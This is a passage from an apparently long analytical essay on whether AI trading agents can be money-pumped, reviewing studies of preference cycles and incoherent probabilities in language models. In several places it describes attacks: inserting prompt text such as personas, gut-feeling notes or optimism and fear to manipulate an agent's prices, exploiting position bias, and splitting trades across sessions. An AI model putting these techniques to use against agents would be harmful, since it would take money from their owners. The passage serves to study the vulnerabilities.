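Gustafsson considers a closely related policy of following a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this policy would block the pump for incomplete preferences if rationality required it, but objects that rationality does not. An agent with no preference between the bicycle and the cheaper camera has no reason, at that point, to care about what it used to own. That may be right, but a developer can build the policy into an agent even if rationality doesn't require it.

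Another objection is that the policy completes the agent's preferences. After the first swap, the agent behaves as if it preferred the bicycle to the cheaper camera, so an observer might conclude that its preferences were complete. However, its choices depend on which item it held first, so no ranking fixed in advance would predict them. Whether we call its preferences complete or incomplete makes no difference to whether it avoids losses.

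Agents in real markets rarely know what they will be offered next. The policy still works if every offer lets the agent keep what it has, because the agent then never holds anything worse than an option it turned down. A new offer that is better than the agent's current holding can't be worse than an option it turned down earlier. If it were, that earlier option would also be better than the current holding, which the policy rules out.

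The policy fails when the agent faces several possible offers and can't coordinate its responses. Suppose a coin toss determines which offer it gets. On heads, it can take the bicycle for free or the camera for a dollar. On tails, it can take the camera for free or the bicycle for a dollar. If it would pay the dollar in both cases, it never turns down anything it prefers, so the policy allows both choices. But the opposite choices would have given it the same even chance of each item for free. An agent that maximised expected utility would never make this mistake.

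An exploiter can do this without a coin by using separate sessions. Suppose the owner's account contains a camera and a bicycle. The exploiter offers one session a camera in return for the bicycle and a dollar, and offers another session a bicycle in return for a camera and a dollar. If both accept, the owner again has a camera and a bicycle but has lost $2. If the sessions shared a record, the policy would stop the second session from paying a dollar to take back a bicycle the agent had already given up.

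### Do models have circular preferences?

In five relevant studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers asked models to choose between options and checked whether their choices were consistent, but never offered them a trade. Cyclic preferences would meet only the first condition for a money pump, because a model may not pay to act on a preference it states.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in a different order and counted a changed answer as a failure. To test transitivity, they took sets of three options, some involving money and some involving moral choices, and asked about every pair in each set. For continuity, they set a guaranteed $20 against a gamble between $30 and $10, raised the chance of the $30 from 0% to 100% in five-point steps, and looked for a single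 point at which the model switched. For independence, they checked whether mixing the same lottery into both options reversed a choice.

Across model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered directly. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so those results partly reflect how well models follow a stated goal. This is the relevant case for a trading agent, because its instructions will usually contain such a goal.

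In one case, with no goal in the prompt, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should say it was indifferent, but then chose the $30. An exploiter who had read only the reasoning would have expected the wrong choice.

Tak and colleagues also found a way to change a model's preferences between one choice and the next. Given a choice between a gamble and a certain sum, Qwen3-4B normally took whichever was worth more on average. When the prompt told it to act as a frightened person, it almost never gambled, even if the gamble was worth 15% more than the certain sum. An exploiter who could insert such text into an agent's conversation could sell the agent a gamble worth $105 for $100, insert the text, and buy the gamble back for about $91. This pump has only two steps and doesn't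 need circular preferences. But no one has tried it with real trades, and Qwen3-4B is much smaller than the models companies usually use to manage money.

The most direct evidence on lotteries comes from *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025). The researchers gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of gambles that psychologists had designed to test transitivity in people. In one set, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, so a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning, as in the three lotteries above. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices.

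The models didn't always give the same answer, so Song and colleagues used two definitions of transitivity that allow for randomness. Under weak stochastic transitivity, a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must also pick A over C at least half the time. Under the mixture model, the answers must look as if the model drew a consistent ranking at random each time and answered from it. Out of 600 statistical comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 involved models that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct.

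The result is reassuring, but the test's design makes it weaker than it looks. Song and colleagues presented each pair of gambles in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked the first gamble listed would therefore appear to choose each gamble 50% of the time, which is consistent with the mixture model. The language models also had to answer with a single token, without reasoning.

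Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve newer models to choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and levels of risk, again without reasoning. For sets of three portfolios in which a model's choices on two pairs implied its choice on the third, they counted how often the third choice agreed. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scored 100%. Seven scored between 95.7% and 99.4%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 85.7%. Buchanan and Foster note that a counterparty could extract wealth from a model whose choices cycled, but their data contained few cycles.

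These scores are averaged over both orders of presentation, which removes any bias towards an option because of its position. An exploiter would want to keep that bias. Given two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models put an average probability of more than 95% on one of the two labels, and most of the open-weight models favoured whichever option came first. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, because the portfolios were the same. But an exploiter could add a small fee to one of them and list it first. If the bias outweighed the fee, the model would pay the fee and get nothing in return, even with perfectly transitive preferences. We don't know how large the fee could be, though the models did respect clear differences in risk and return once the researchers had corrected for position.

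Larger models were usually a little more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, though scores were too high for size to make much difference. Qwen3 scored 95.7% at 8 billion parameters and 98.3% at 14 billion, and Llama 3.1 scored 99.4% at 8 billion and 100% at 70 billion.

### Random answers and true cycles

A model can appear to have circular preferences without having any preferences. Suppose it chooses at random between each pair of three options. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, so a quarter of such tests will show a circle. If an exploiter then offered the three trades in order, the model would accept all three only one time in eight, whereas a model with truly circular preferences would accept them every time.

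Randomness doesn't make an agent safe, though. If the agent doesn't remember earlier offers, the exploiter can repeat each one until the agent accepts. An agent that ignored the fee and accepted half of all swaps at a dollar each would soon run out of money, even with only two items to swap. But random choice usually matters most when two options are about equally good, and a fee makes one of them worse. So the exploiter's income depends on how quickly the agent's acceptance rate falls as the fee rises, and none of these studies included a fee.

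Researchers often assume that a language model has one underlying ranking and that its inconsistencies are random errors. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), for example, fitted a statistical model that makes this assumption to language models' choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the assumption on seven open-weight models. In each of four categories, the models compared 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. They saw every pair in both orders and with four different wordings.

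If each item has a fixed score and the errors are independent, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A must be chosen over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Nearly every combination of model and category violated this condition. When Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, the violations remained statistically significant in every combination.

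Most of this inconsistency is no use to an exploiter. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. It fails the strong test because 60% is less than 80%, but it still ranks A above B and B above C, so an exploiter has no cycle of trades to use. Chawla and colleagues also found circular preferences. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

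They propose that a model contains several rankings, each internally consistent, and uses one of them for each answer. This often predicted the models' choices better than a single noisy ranking did. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for the runaway-car dilemmas, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one. The authors suggest that models absorb conflicting values from the many people who wrote their training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3 7B also needed 4.9 rankings for city populations, which aren't a matter of values. In tests on artificial data, the method became less reliable when there were five rankings to recover.

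If the explanation is correct, an agent's exposure depends on how long it keeps to one ranking. Suppose it is equally likely to use any of these three:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

An agent whose ranking of A, B and C varies can pick A over B two times out of three, and likewise B over C and C over A. If the agent keeps the same ranking throughout a session, nobody can pump it within that session, because each ranking is consistent. If the exploiter makes the three offers in separate sessions, the agent will accept all three about 30% of the time. An exploiter who can repeat refused offers will need four or five offers per loop, on average, instead of three. The statistical model that Chawla and colleagues use draws a new ranking for every comparison, so their results don't show how long real agents keep the same ranking.

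Asking the model many times and acting on the majority answer would reduce the randomness, but it would also make the cycle permanent instead of occasional. The majority answers are A over B, B over C and C over A, so the agent would accept every offer in the loop.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found much less support for mixtures. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and avoiding physical harm, at six levels of severity. Each model made one set of 21 comparisons for each combination of severity level and presentation order, 60 sets in total. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking repeatedly, so sampling noise couldn't affect the results.

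Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of consistent rankings. A single ranking fitted 36 sets if the model had to follow it at least half the time, but only eight if it had to follow it 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent and accounted for six of those eight.

Part of the disagreement with Chawla and colleagues may come from how Wasson and colleagues combined their data. When they averaged each model's answers over all levels of severity and both orders, a mixture of rankings fitted four of the five models. The averages produced neat rankings that, for at least three of these models, matched none of the individual sets. The two studies also set different standards, since Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predict choices better than one, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture fits at all.

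In each of the 24 sets that no single ranking fitted, the model's more likely answers form at least one cycle. These sets are the closest thing in these studies to truly cyclic preferences. At a temperature of zero, the same questions would in theory produce the same cycle every time. Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, physical harm went from the worst violation in Grok's ranking to the second least bad. An exploiter who controlled the wording could therefore choose from even more cycles. But an exploiter has nothing to sell when the model is only judging which of two wrongs is worse. The same kind of test found few cycles in choices over gambles and portfolios, where an exploiter would have something to trade.

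## Do language models give consistent probabilities to related events?

Contradictory probabilities are more useful to an exploiter than contradictory moral judgments, because people can write a contract on almost any event. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that answers questions by predicting the next word, including a language model, will inevitably state incoherent probabilities and is certain to lose money if it bets on them.

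### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein assumes that the model's word probabilities are consistent with what the words mean. For example, "yes" is as probable when someone asks whether a claim is true as "no" is when someone asks whether it is false. Goldstein argues that even a model that meets this assumption will contradict itself.

Suppose events A and B can't both happen, and the model is torn between three views of their chances:

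| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. When a user asks for the chance of A, the most likely answer is 30%, with a probability of 0.4. For B it is 40%, also with a probability of 0.4. But the chance of "A or B" is 30% in both views 2 and 3, so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and is more likely than 70%. A model that always gives its most likely answer will therefore give 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B".

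Goldstein then imagines a casino that asks the model to price bets that pay $100. The model buys the bet on A for $30 and the bet on B for $40, then sells the bet on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens. For contracts that pay 1, the loss is about 0.13 per contract, compared with 0.05 in the rate-cut example.

A person with the same doubts would average the three views by weight and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. The model's answers are incoherent because it picks the most popular answer to each question separately, and those answers come from different views. Goldstein makes a parallel argument about preferences, in which majorities among several consistent rankings form a cycle.

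The contradiction arises only when no view has a weight of more than half, and the less likely views disagree about A and about B but agree about the combination. Goldstein expects this kind of doubt to be common, because models learn from texts that contain many opinions about how likely things are, and training penalises extreme predictions.

### Words, answers and whole systems

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, point out that a language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the texts it might produce. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation therefore add up to less than 1, whereas the chances that a claim is true and that it is false add up to exactly 1. They are right, but the chance that a model will write "the bank will cut rates" is not its price for a bet on a cut. A model could reliably answer 60% for a cut and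 40% for no cut, however unlikely it was to write either sentence unprompted.

Goldstein's argument is about the answers, so it is more relevant to trading. It shows how incoherence can arise, but not that it must. A model could learn to state the average of its views instead of the most popular one, and training that rewarded accurate forecasts would encourage this. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. In Goldstein's example, answering 21% for A gives the best expected Brier score.

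Goldstein replies to a similar suggestion by saying that learning to predict text discourages a model from being certain which number to state. But companies train their models further after that stage, and Goldstein treats this later training as irrelevant. A model that chose at random among three answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would give the same answer five times in a row less than 2% of the time, whereas GPT-OSS-120B did so for 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions.

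A developer can remove the contradiction in the example by sampling many answers and averaging them, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". Taking the most common answer to each question would keep the contradiction. Goldstein says that drawing answers at random makes a model less coherent, which is true of single answers but not of these averages.

The argument is weakest when applied to a whole system. Goldstein accepts that a model may avoid contradictions within one conversation, because it can use its earlier answers of 30% and 40% to work out that the third should be 70%. Ordinary software could also calculate the third price from the other two, in which case next-word prediction wouldn't set it. Goldstein suggests that people might one day use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system, but concedes that a system that remembers its choices might avoid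 them.

Even where the argument applies, it doesn't establish how large the contradictions are. Their size has to be measured, because an agent with a wide enough half-spread can't be exploited through small ones.

### Early tests

A consistency check compares a model's answers about logically related events, so researchers can run one before the outcomes are known. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran four kinds of check on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. For an event and its opposite, a violation was strong if the two probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers were strong violations for 52.6% of pairs, and GPT-4's for 10.9%.

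GPT-4 improved less on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. It strongly violated the rule in 58.8% of cases, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. These rates overstate the inconsistency. The score for this check is the square root of the discrepancy, so a discrepancy as small as 0.04 counts as a strong violation.

Fluri and colleagues compared rewordings of a question with repetitions of it and found that random variation explained less than 20% of the strong violations of consistency. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions.

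Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events with middling probabilities, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a theory of human judgment may explain both patterns. In that theory, people imagine a few cases, count how often the event happens, and adjust the result towards the middle.

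### Ten checks on forecasting models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) built an automated system that writes related questions, collects a model's forecasts and measures how badly they conflict. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. All concerned events in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

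GPT-4o then wrote the opposite of each question, a reworded version, and combinations with other questions. To avoid strange combinations, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%, a model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets of questions that lacked the intended logical structure.

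In one set of questions, the forecaster separately estimates the probability that the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, that Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then, and that both will happen. To be consistent, its probability for both must not exceed its probability for either event.

The table below lists all ten checks, with P(A) standing for the stated probability of A. It also gives the failure rates of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and the correlation across forecasters between the size of the violations and the Brier score. In each pair of figures, the first is for questions from forecasting sites and the second is for questions from news articles.

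| Check | What must hold | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Reworded questions get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
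| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

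### Measuring a violation in money

Paleka and colleagues measured violations of all ten checks on a single scale, the profit they would give an exploiter. Their arbitrage metric treats the model's probabilities as the prices of an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade but changes its price as people buy and sell. Someone who moves the price of a contract from *p* to *q* earns ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. The metric is the largest total profit that an exploiter can guarantee on the related contracts. It doesn't need a cap on stakes, because each trade moves the price, leaving less to gain from the next.

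Take the rate-cut example, with its prices of 0.60 and 0.50. The exploiter moves them to *x* and 1 − *x*, which add up to 1, and earns

- ln(*x*/0.60) + ln(*x*/0.50) if the bank cuts rates
- ln((1 − *x*)/0.40) + ln((1 − *x*)/0.50) if it doesn't.

A higher *x* increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when they are equal. That requires *x*²/0.30 = (1 − *x*)²/0.20, which gives *x* = 0.5505. The exploiter then earns about 0.0102 in either case. For any prices *p* and *q* of an event and its opposite, the same steps give a profit of

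−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

Paleka and colleagues count a result of 0.01 or more as a failure, so the rate-cut example only just fails. They also use a statistical measure that allows for noise. It compares each violation with the errors expected from a forecaster that estimates every probability from 400 simulated futures.

Failure rates under the arbitrage metric don't measure how much an exploiter could earn from an agent with fixed prices. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1, so prices of 0.01 for an event and 0.95 for its opposite fail, while 0.50 and 0.59 pass. At fixed prices, an exploiter would earn 0.045 per contract on the second pair and only 0.02 on the first, even though the first is the one that fails.

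Exploiting violations of the conditional checks also requires an unusual contract, a bet on B that refunds its price if A doesn't happen. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50, B given A 0.60, and both together 0.40, although the first two imply 0.30. The exploiter sells the model a contract on both for 0.40, buys six tenths of a contract on A for 0.30, and buys the conditional contract on B for 0.60. The exploiter then earns 0.10 whatever happens. Without the conditional contract, the model's probability for B given A is not a price, and there may be no Dutch book.

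### Reasoning, accuracy and consistency

The tests covered eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, and some models answered both with and without written reasoning.

Reasoning did not reliably make answers more consistent. On the questions from news articles, GPT-4o-mini, which gave only a number, failed less often than o1-mini on seven of the ten checks. It failed the negation check 43% of the time, compared with 52% for o1-mini, and the paraphrase check 27% of the time, compared with 53%. o1-mini did better on the conditional check, failing 66% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o-mini.

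Some of these failures may come from the questions, because a negated question can have slightly different rules for what counts as "yes", although Paleka and colleagues used a model to screen out such cases. Someone trying to exploit an agent has the same problem when two contracts look like opposites but settle under different rules.

More consistent models usually forecast better. Across all the checks, the correlation between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score was 0.62 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 for the news questions. This partly reflects general ability, since error rates on a broad knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional check correlated with the Brier score much more strongly than the knowledge test did, but Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested only a small selection of forecasters.

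The negation check is an exception. On the news questions, models with larger violations of it had slightly better Brier scores.

A model can also pass some checks without any skill at forecasting. If it answered 50% to everything, it would pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Paleka and colleagues designed a forecaster to repair particular violations, and it became more consistent on the checks for those violations but not reliably more accurate.

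### Lawful but implausible forecasts

Newer forecasting agents seem to do much better on simple checks. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a 2026 analysis by FutureSearch, which builds such agents, reports that frontier agents rarely fail these checks outright. The company gives no failure rate. Its agents also differ from the models above in that each spends several minutes on a question and reads dozens of web pages.

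FutureSearch therefore looks for forecasts that obey the laws of probability but make little sense together. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are coherent because Austria is one of those countries and has the lower probability. But together they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it will invade Austria.

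An exploiter can't make a sure profit from these prices. Buying the broad contract at 0.08 and selling the one on Austria at 0.07 costs 0.01. The pair pays 1 if Russia invades another country but not Austria, and otherwise the exploiter loses the 0.01. This may be an excellent bet for someone who knows more than the agent about Russia's likely targets, but it is still a risk. If the agent had priced Austria at 0.09, the exploiter would have received 0.01 at the start and could never have lost it.

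FutureSearch measured this wider kind of inconsistency by how far an agent's forecasts moved when a model reviewed them across related questions and revised those that didn't fit together. Averaged over all the questions, the change ranged among nine agents from 0.96 percentage points for one that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 2.04 for one that used Claude Sonnet 5. The agents that needed less revision were generally more accurate on a shared set of 1,430 questions, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

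The revisions improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, though only four of the gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was 0.0031, for the Sonnet 5 agent. FutureSearch attributes the gains to a more consistent view of the world. But the reviewer is also a forecaster, so some of the gain may come from a second opinion. Some of the changes may also reflect the reviewer's disagreement with an agent's forecasts rather than conflicts between those forecasts.

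These figures also suggest a limit on sure profits. As the stock example showed, an exploiter who may trade up to one contract per event can guarantee a profit no larger than the total adjustment needed to make the prices coherent. If the revised forecasts are coherent, an exploiter trading at the original forecasts could guarantee at most 0.96 to 2.04 cents per question on one-dollar contracts. The true figure is probably much lower, since most of the revisions presumably changed forecasts that were coherent but implausible.

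### Quick judgments

Models still contradict themselves when they judge quickly and have little information. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models short descriptions of 60 situations, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked separately for the probability of a good outcome and the probability of the corresponding bad outcome, which should add up to 100%. For 14 models, the average total was too high by 4.2 to 16.6 points. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was too low by 5.1 and 7.7 points. GPT-5.4's average total was 110%, the same as in the rate-cut example.

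A consistent bias like this would help an exploiter, who could fix their stakes before seeing any prices and still profit, unlike the bettor in Kato's example. If GPT-5.4 traded at its stated probabilities, someone who always sold it both contracts would make about 0.10 per pair on average, but could lose on individual pairs. In one case, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, so selling it both contracts would lose 0.08. An exploiter who saw both prices first would buy that pair instead.

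The bias disappeared when the description stated the probability, for instance that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants. All the models then gave that figure, and their answers added up to 100%. An agent that can see a market price might be similarly consistent, whereas one that has to price an unusual private bet has no such guide. The format may also have contributed to the bias, because the models had to give a number before explaining it in a sentence or two.

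Later training has a large effect, contrary to Goldstein's view that it is irrelevant. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after their developers trained them for chat. The average total for Qwen3-14B fell from 16.1 points too high to 0.1 too low, while the average for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 6.4 too low to 18.7 too high. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out to give an average near zero, but these changes show that the bias is not a fixed consequence of next-word prediction.

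Cho and Koshiyama also tested five models on conjunctions, where the probability of two things happening together must not exceed the probability of either. Each violation of this rule would allow a Dutch book. Gemini Flash 3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made no errors in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

The same models did much worse on a test of monotonicity, which checks whether a probability keeps moving in the right direction as the evidence gets stronger. In English, the probability moved in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of comparisons. In other languages, the rate for the three models with full results ranged from 26% to 47%.

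These reversals don't provide a sure profit. If a model gives a well-prepared student a lower chance of passing than a less prepared one, its estimates are poor, but they concern different situations and no law of probability connects them. In contrast, Fluri and colleagues checked monotonicity by asking how many people would have climbed Everest by successive years, a total that can't fall. If an agent priced a contract on the later total below one on the earlier total, an exploiter could guarantee a profit by buying the later contract and selling the earlier one.

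Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make models more coherent on harder checks. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, the rule behind the expected-evidence check. The most coherent model was about 4.5 times as coherent as the least. Persistent violations on particular questions were unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning and tended to signal a wrong answer. An exploiter could look for such questions in advance, since the violations would probably remain when it was time to trade.

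A bias in stated probabilities may not carry over to decisions. In a small pilot with seven models and ten situations, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, how strongly it would recommend the alternative. GPT-5.4's two ratings added up to 63 on average, although its probabilities for good and bad outcomes had added up to 110%. Five of the other six models also gave probabilities that totaled more than 100% but ratings that totaled less than 100.

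## How large a guaranteed profit do models' stated probabilities allow?

An exploiter's income depends on the size of a model's contradictions, which failure rates don't measure. Andrews and Sarkar measured this size in 15 models, using the linear program described earlier.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days at random between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 cases. For each case, the model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name, and forecast the next day's return. As in the stock example above, Andrews and Sarkar measured returns in standard deviations and sorted them into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model priced each event in a separate session, without access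 to its other 13 answers.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 per contract for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a small open-weight model. On 1,000 one-dollar contracts, that is about $2 and $199. Rounding can't explain even the smaller figure, because the prompt asked for four decimal places, and rounding at that precision allows a profit of at most 0.00005.

The other 13 models fell between these two. The five newest, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, all allowed a larger average profit than GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A more capable model is evidently not always more coherent. Each model ran with its provider's default amount of reasoning, which may account for part of the difference.

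Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for their more detailed experiments partly because it had already looked unusually coherent in early trials on other data. Those experiments therefore start from the most coherent of the 15 models.

Its average also understates the guaranteed profit in a few cases. The profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases, at least 0.005 in 15 and at least 0.01 in six, and an exploiter would trade only on the worst. A half-spread of 0.01 would remove the Dutch book in all but about six cases, and few traders would object to it. Mistral Small 3.2 would need a half-spread of about 0.20 to remove a Dutch book of 0.199. It would then pay 0.30 and charge 0.70 for a contract it valued at 0.50, and hardly anyone would trade with it.

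The models were similarly accurate, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the guaranteed profits they allowed differed by a factor of almost 100. The rankings by accuracy and by guaranteed profit were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen these months in their training data, which could have improved their Brier scores. Even so, a good forecasting record is a poor guide to how much an exploiter could extract, because models with nearly the same record can allow very different profits.

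Nobody could have collected these profits, because the models only made forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar chose stock returns because the logical relations between the events are known exactly, and because real markets offer contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stock's return falls in a certain range.

### Events that depend on each other

A trading agent may have to price events that involve several stocks or several days. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B received the returns of two stocks and priced the usual 14 events for each, plus 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling by more than one standard deviation. Including the joint events raised the guaranteed profit by an average of 0.0024 per contract, more than the whole profit in the original test. Joint events that linked different days also raised it.

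Without the joint events, no logical relation connects the prices for the two stocks. The best Dutch book therefore puts the whole stake on whichever stock the model has priced less coherently, so adding a second stock raises the guaranteed profit only if the model prices it less coherently than the first.

The joint events might have raised the profit simply by giving the exploiter more contracts to choose from. Andrews and Sarkar checked this by comparing sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were logically related. In a linked set, four of the probabilities had to add up to a fifth. For instance, the chance that stock A falls sharply must equal the sum of the chances that it does so while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. In a dispersed set, the four joint events involved different ranges of stock A, so this equation didn't apply. The linked sets allowed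 about 0.001 more profit per contract when the events involved two stocks and 0.002 more when they involved two days.

The guaranteed profit was larger for distant events, at between 0.007 and 0.008 per contract for a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead. That is three to four times the figure for the next day. The prompt may have contributed to the difference, since for distant dates it was longer because it also asked the model to assume that the stock would still be trading. Contracts on distant events would tie up an exploiter's money for years.

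### Information and irrelevant remarks

Extra information sometimes made the prices less coherent. The guaranteed profit shrank when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range. It rose slightly when the prompt named the company, and much more when the prompt also included a news headline, possibly because the model can interpret a headline differently across 14 separate sessions. The effect of headlines matters for trading agents because most of them read news.

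Instructions on how to forecast also greatly raised the profit. The model was told to count how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range, use the proportions as starting estimates and then apply its own judgment. If it had counted correctly and used the proportions unchanged, its prices would have been coherent, because proportions of the same 60 days always add up. The conflicts must have come from miscounting or from the model's judgment.

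The irrelevant notes mentioned earlier, about coffee and phone batteries, are two of a set of seven. Andrews and Sarkar report that such notes can increase incoherence about tenfold, which would raise the guaranteed profit from 0.002 to roughly 0.02 per contract. The two notes with the largest effects were an expression of optimism and a remark from someone who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A note expressing fear about the stock and one mentioning savings invested in it also had significant effects. The only note they don't list as significant professed a love of gambling.

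The gut feeling may work by pulling every answer towards 70%, so that the stated probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to more than 1, though Andrews and Sarkar didn't test this explanation. They put the same note in all 14 sessions, but an exploiter could express optimism in the session where the agent buys and fear in the one where it sells.

### Separate sessions as a source of conflict

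The most effective remedy was to put all 14 questions in one request, which reduced the guaranteed profit to about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped. But when Andrews and Sarkar paired events that were less closely related, the prices became less coherent than when the model answered each question alone. Adding questions to a request therefore doesn't help by itself, but it seems to help when the model can infer one answer from another.

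Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers helped only a little. Averaging works when a model's answers are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, as in Goldstein's example. But GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its first answer, so averaging usually left the error unchanged.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about politics, business and technology. They took questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench and wrote related versions of them, making 30 scenarios in all:

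- Ten asked about an event and its opposite, whose probabilities must add up to 1.
- Ten asked about the same event in two different wordings.
- Ten asked about six increasingly demanding thresholds, such as Bitcoin exceeding $80,000, $90,000 and so on up to $120,000. The probability must never rise from one threshold to the next.

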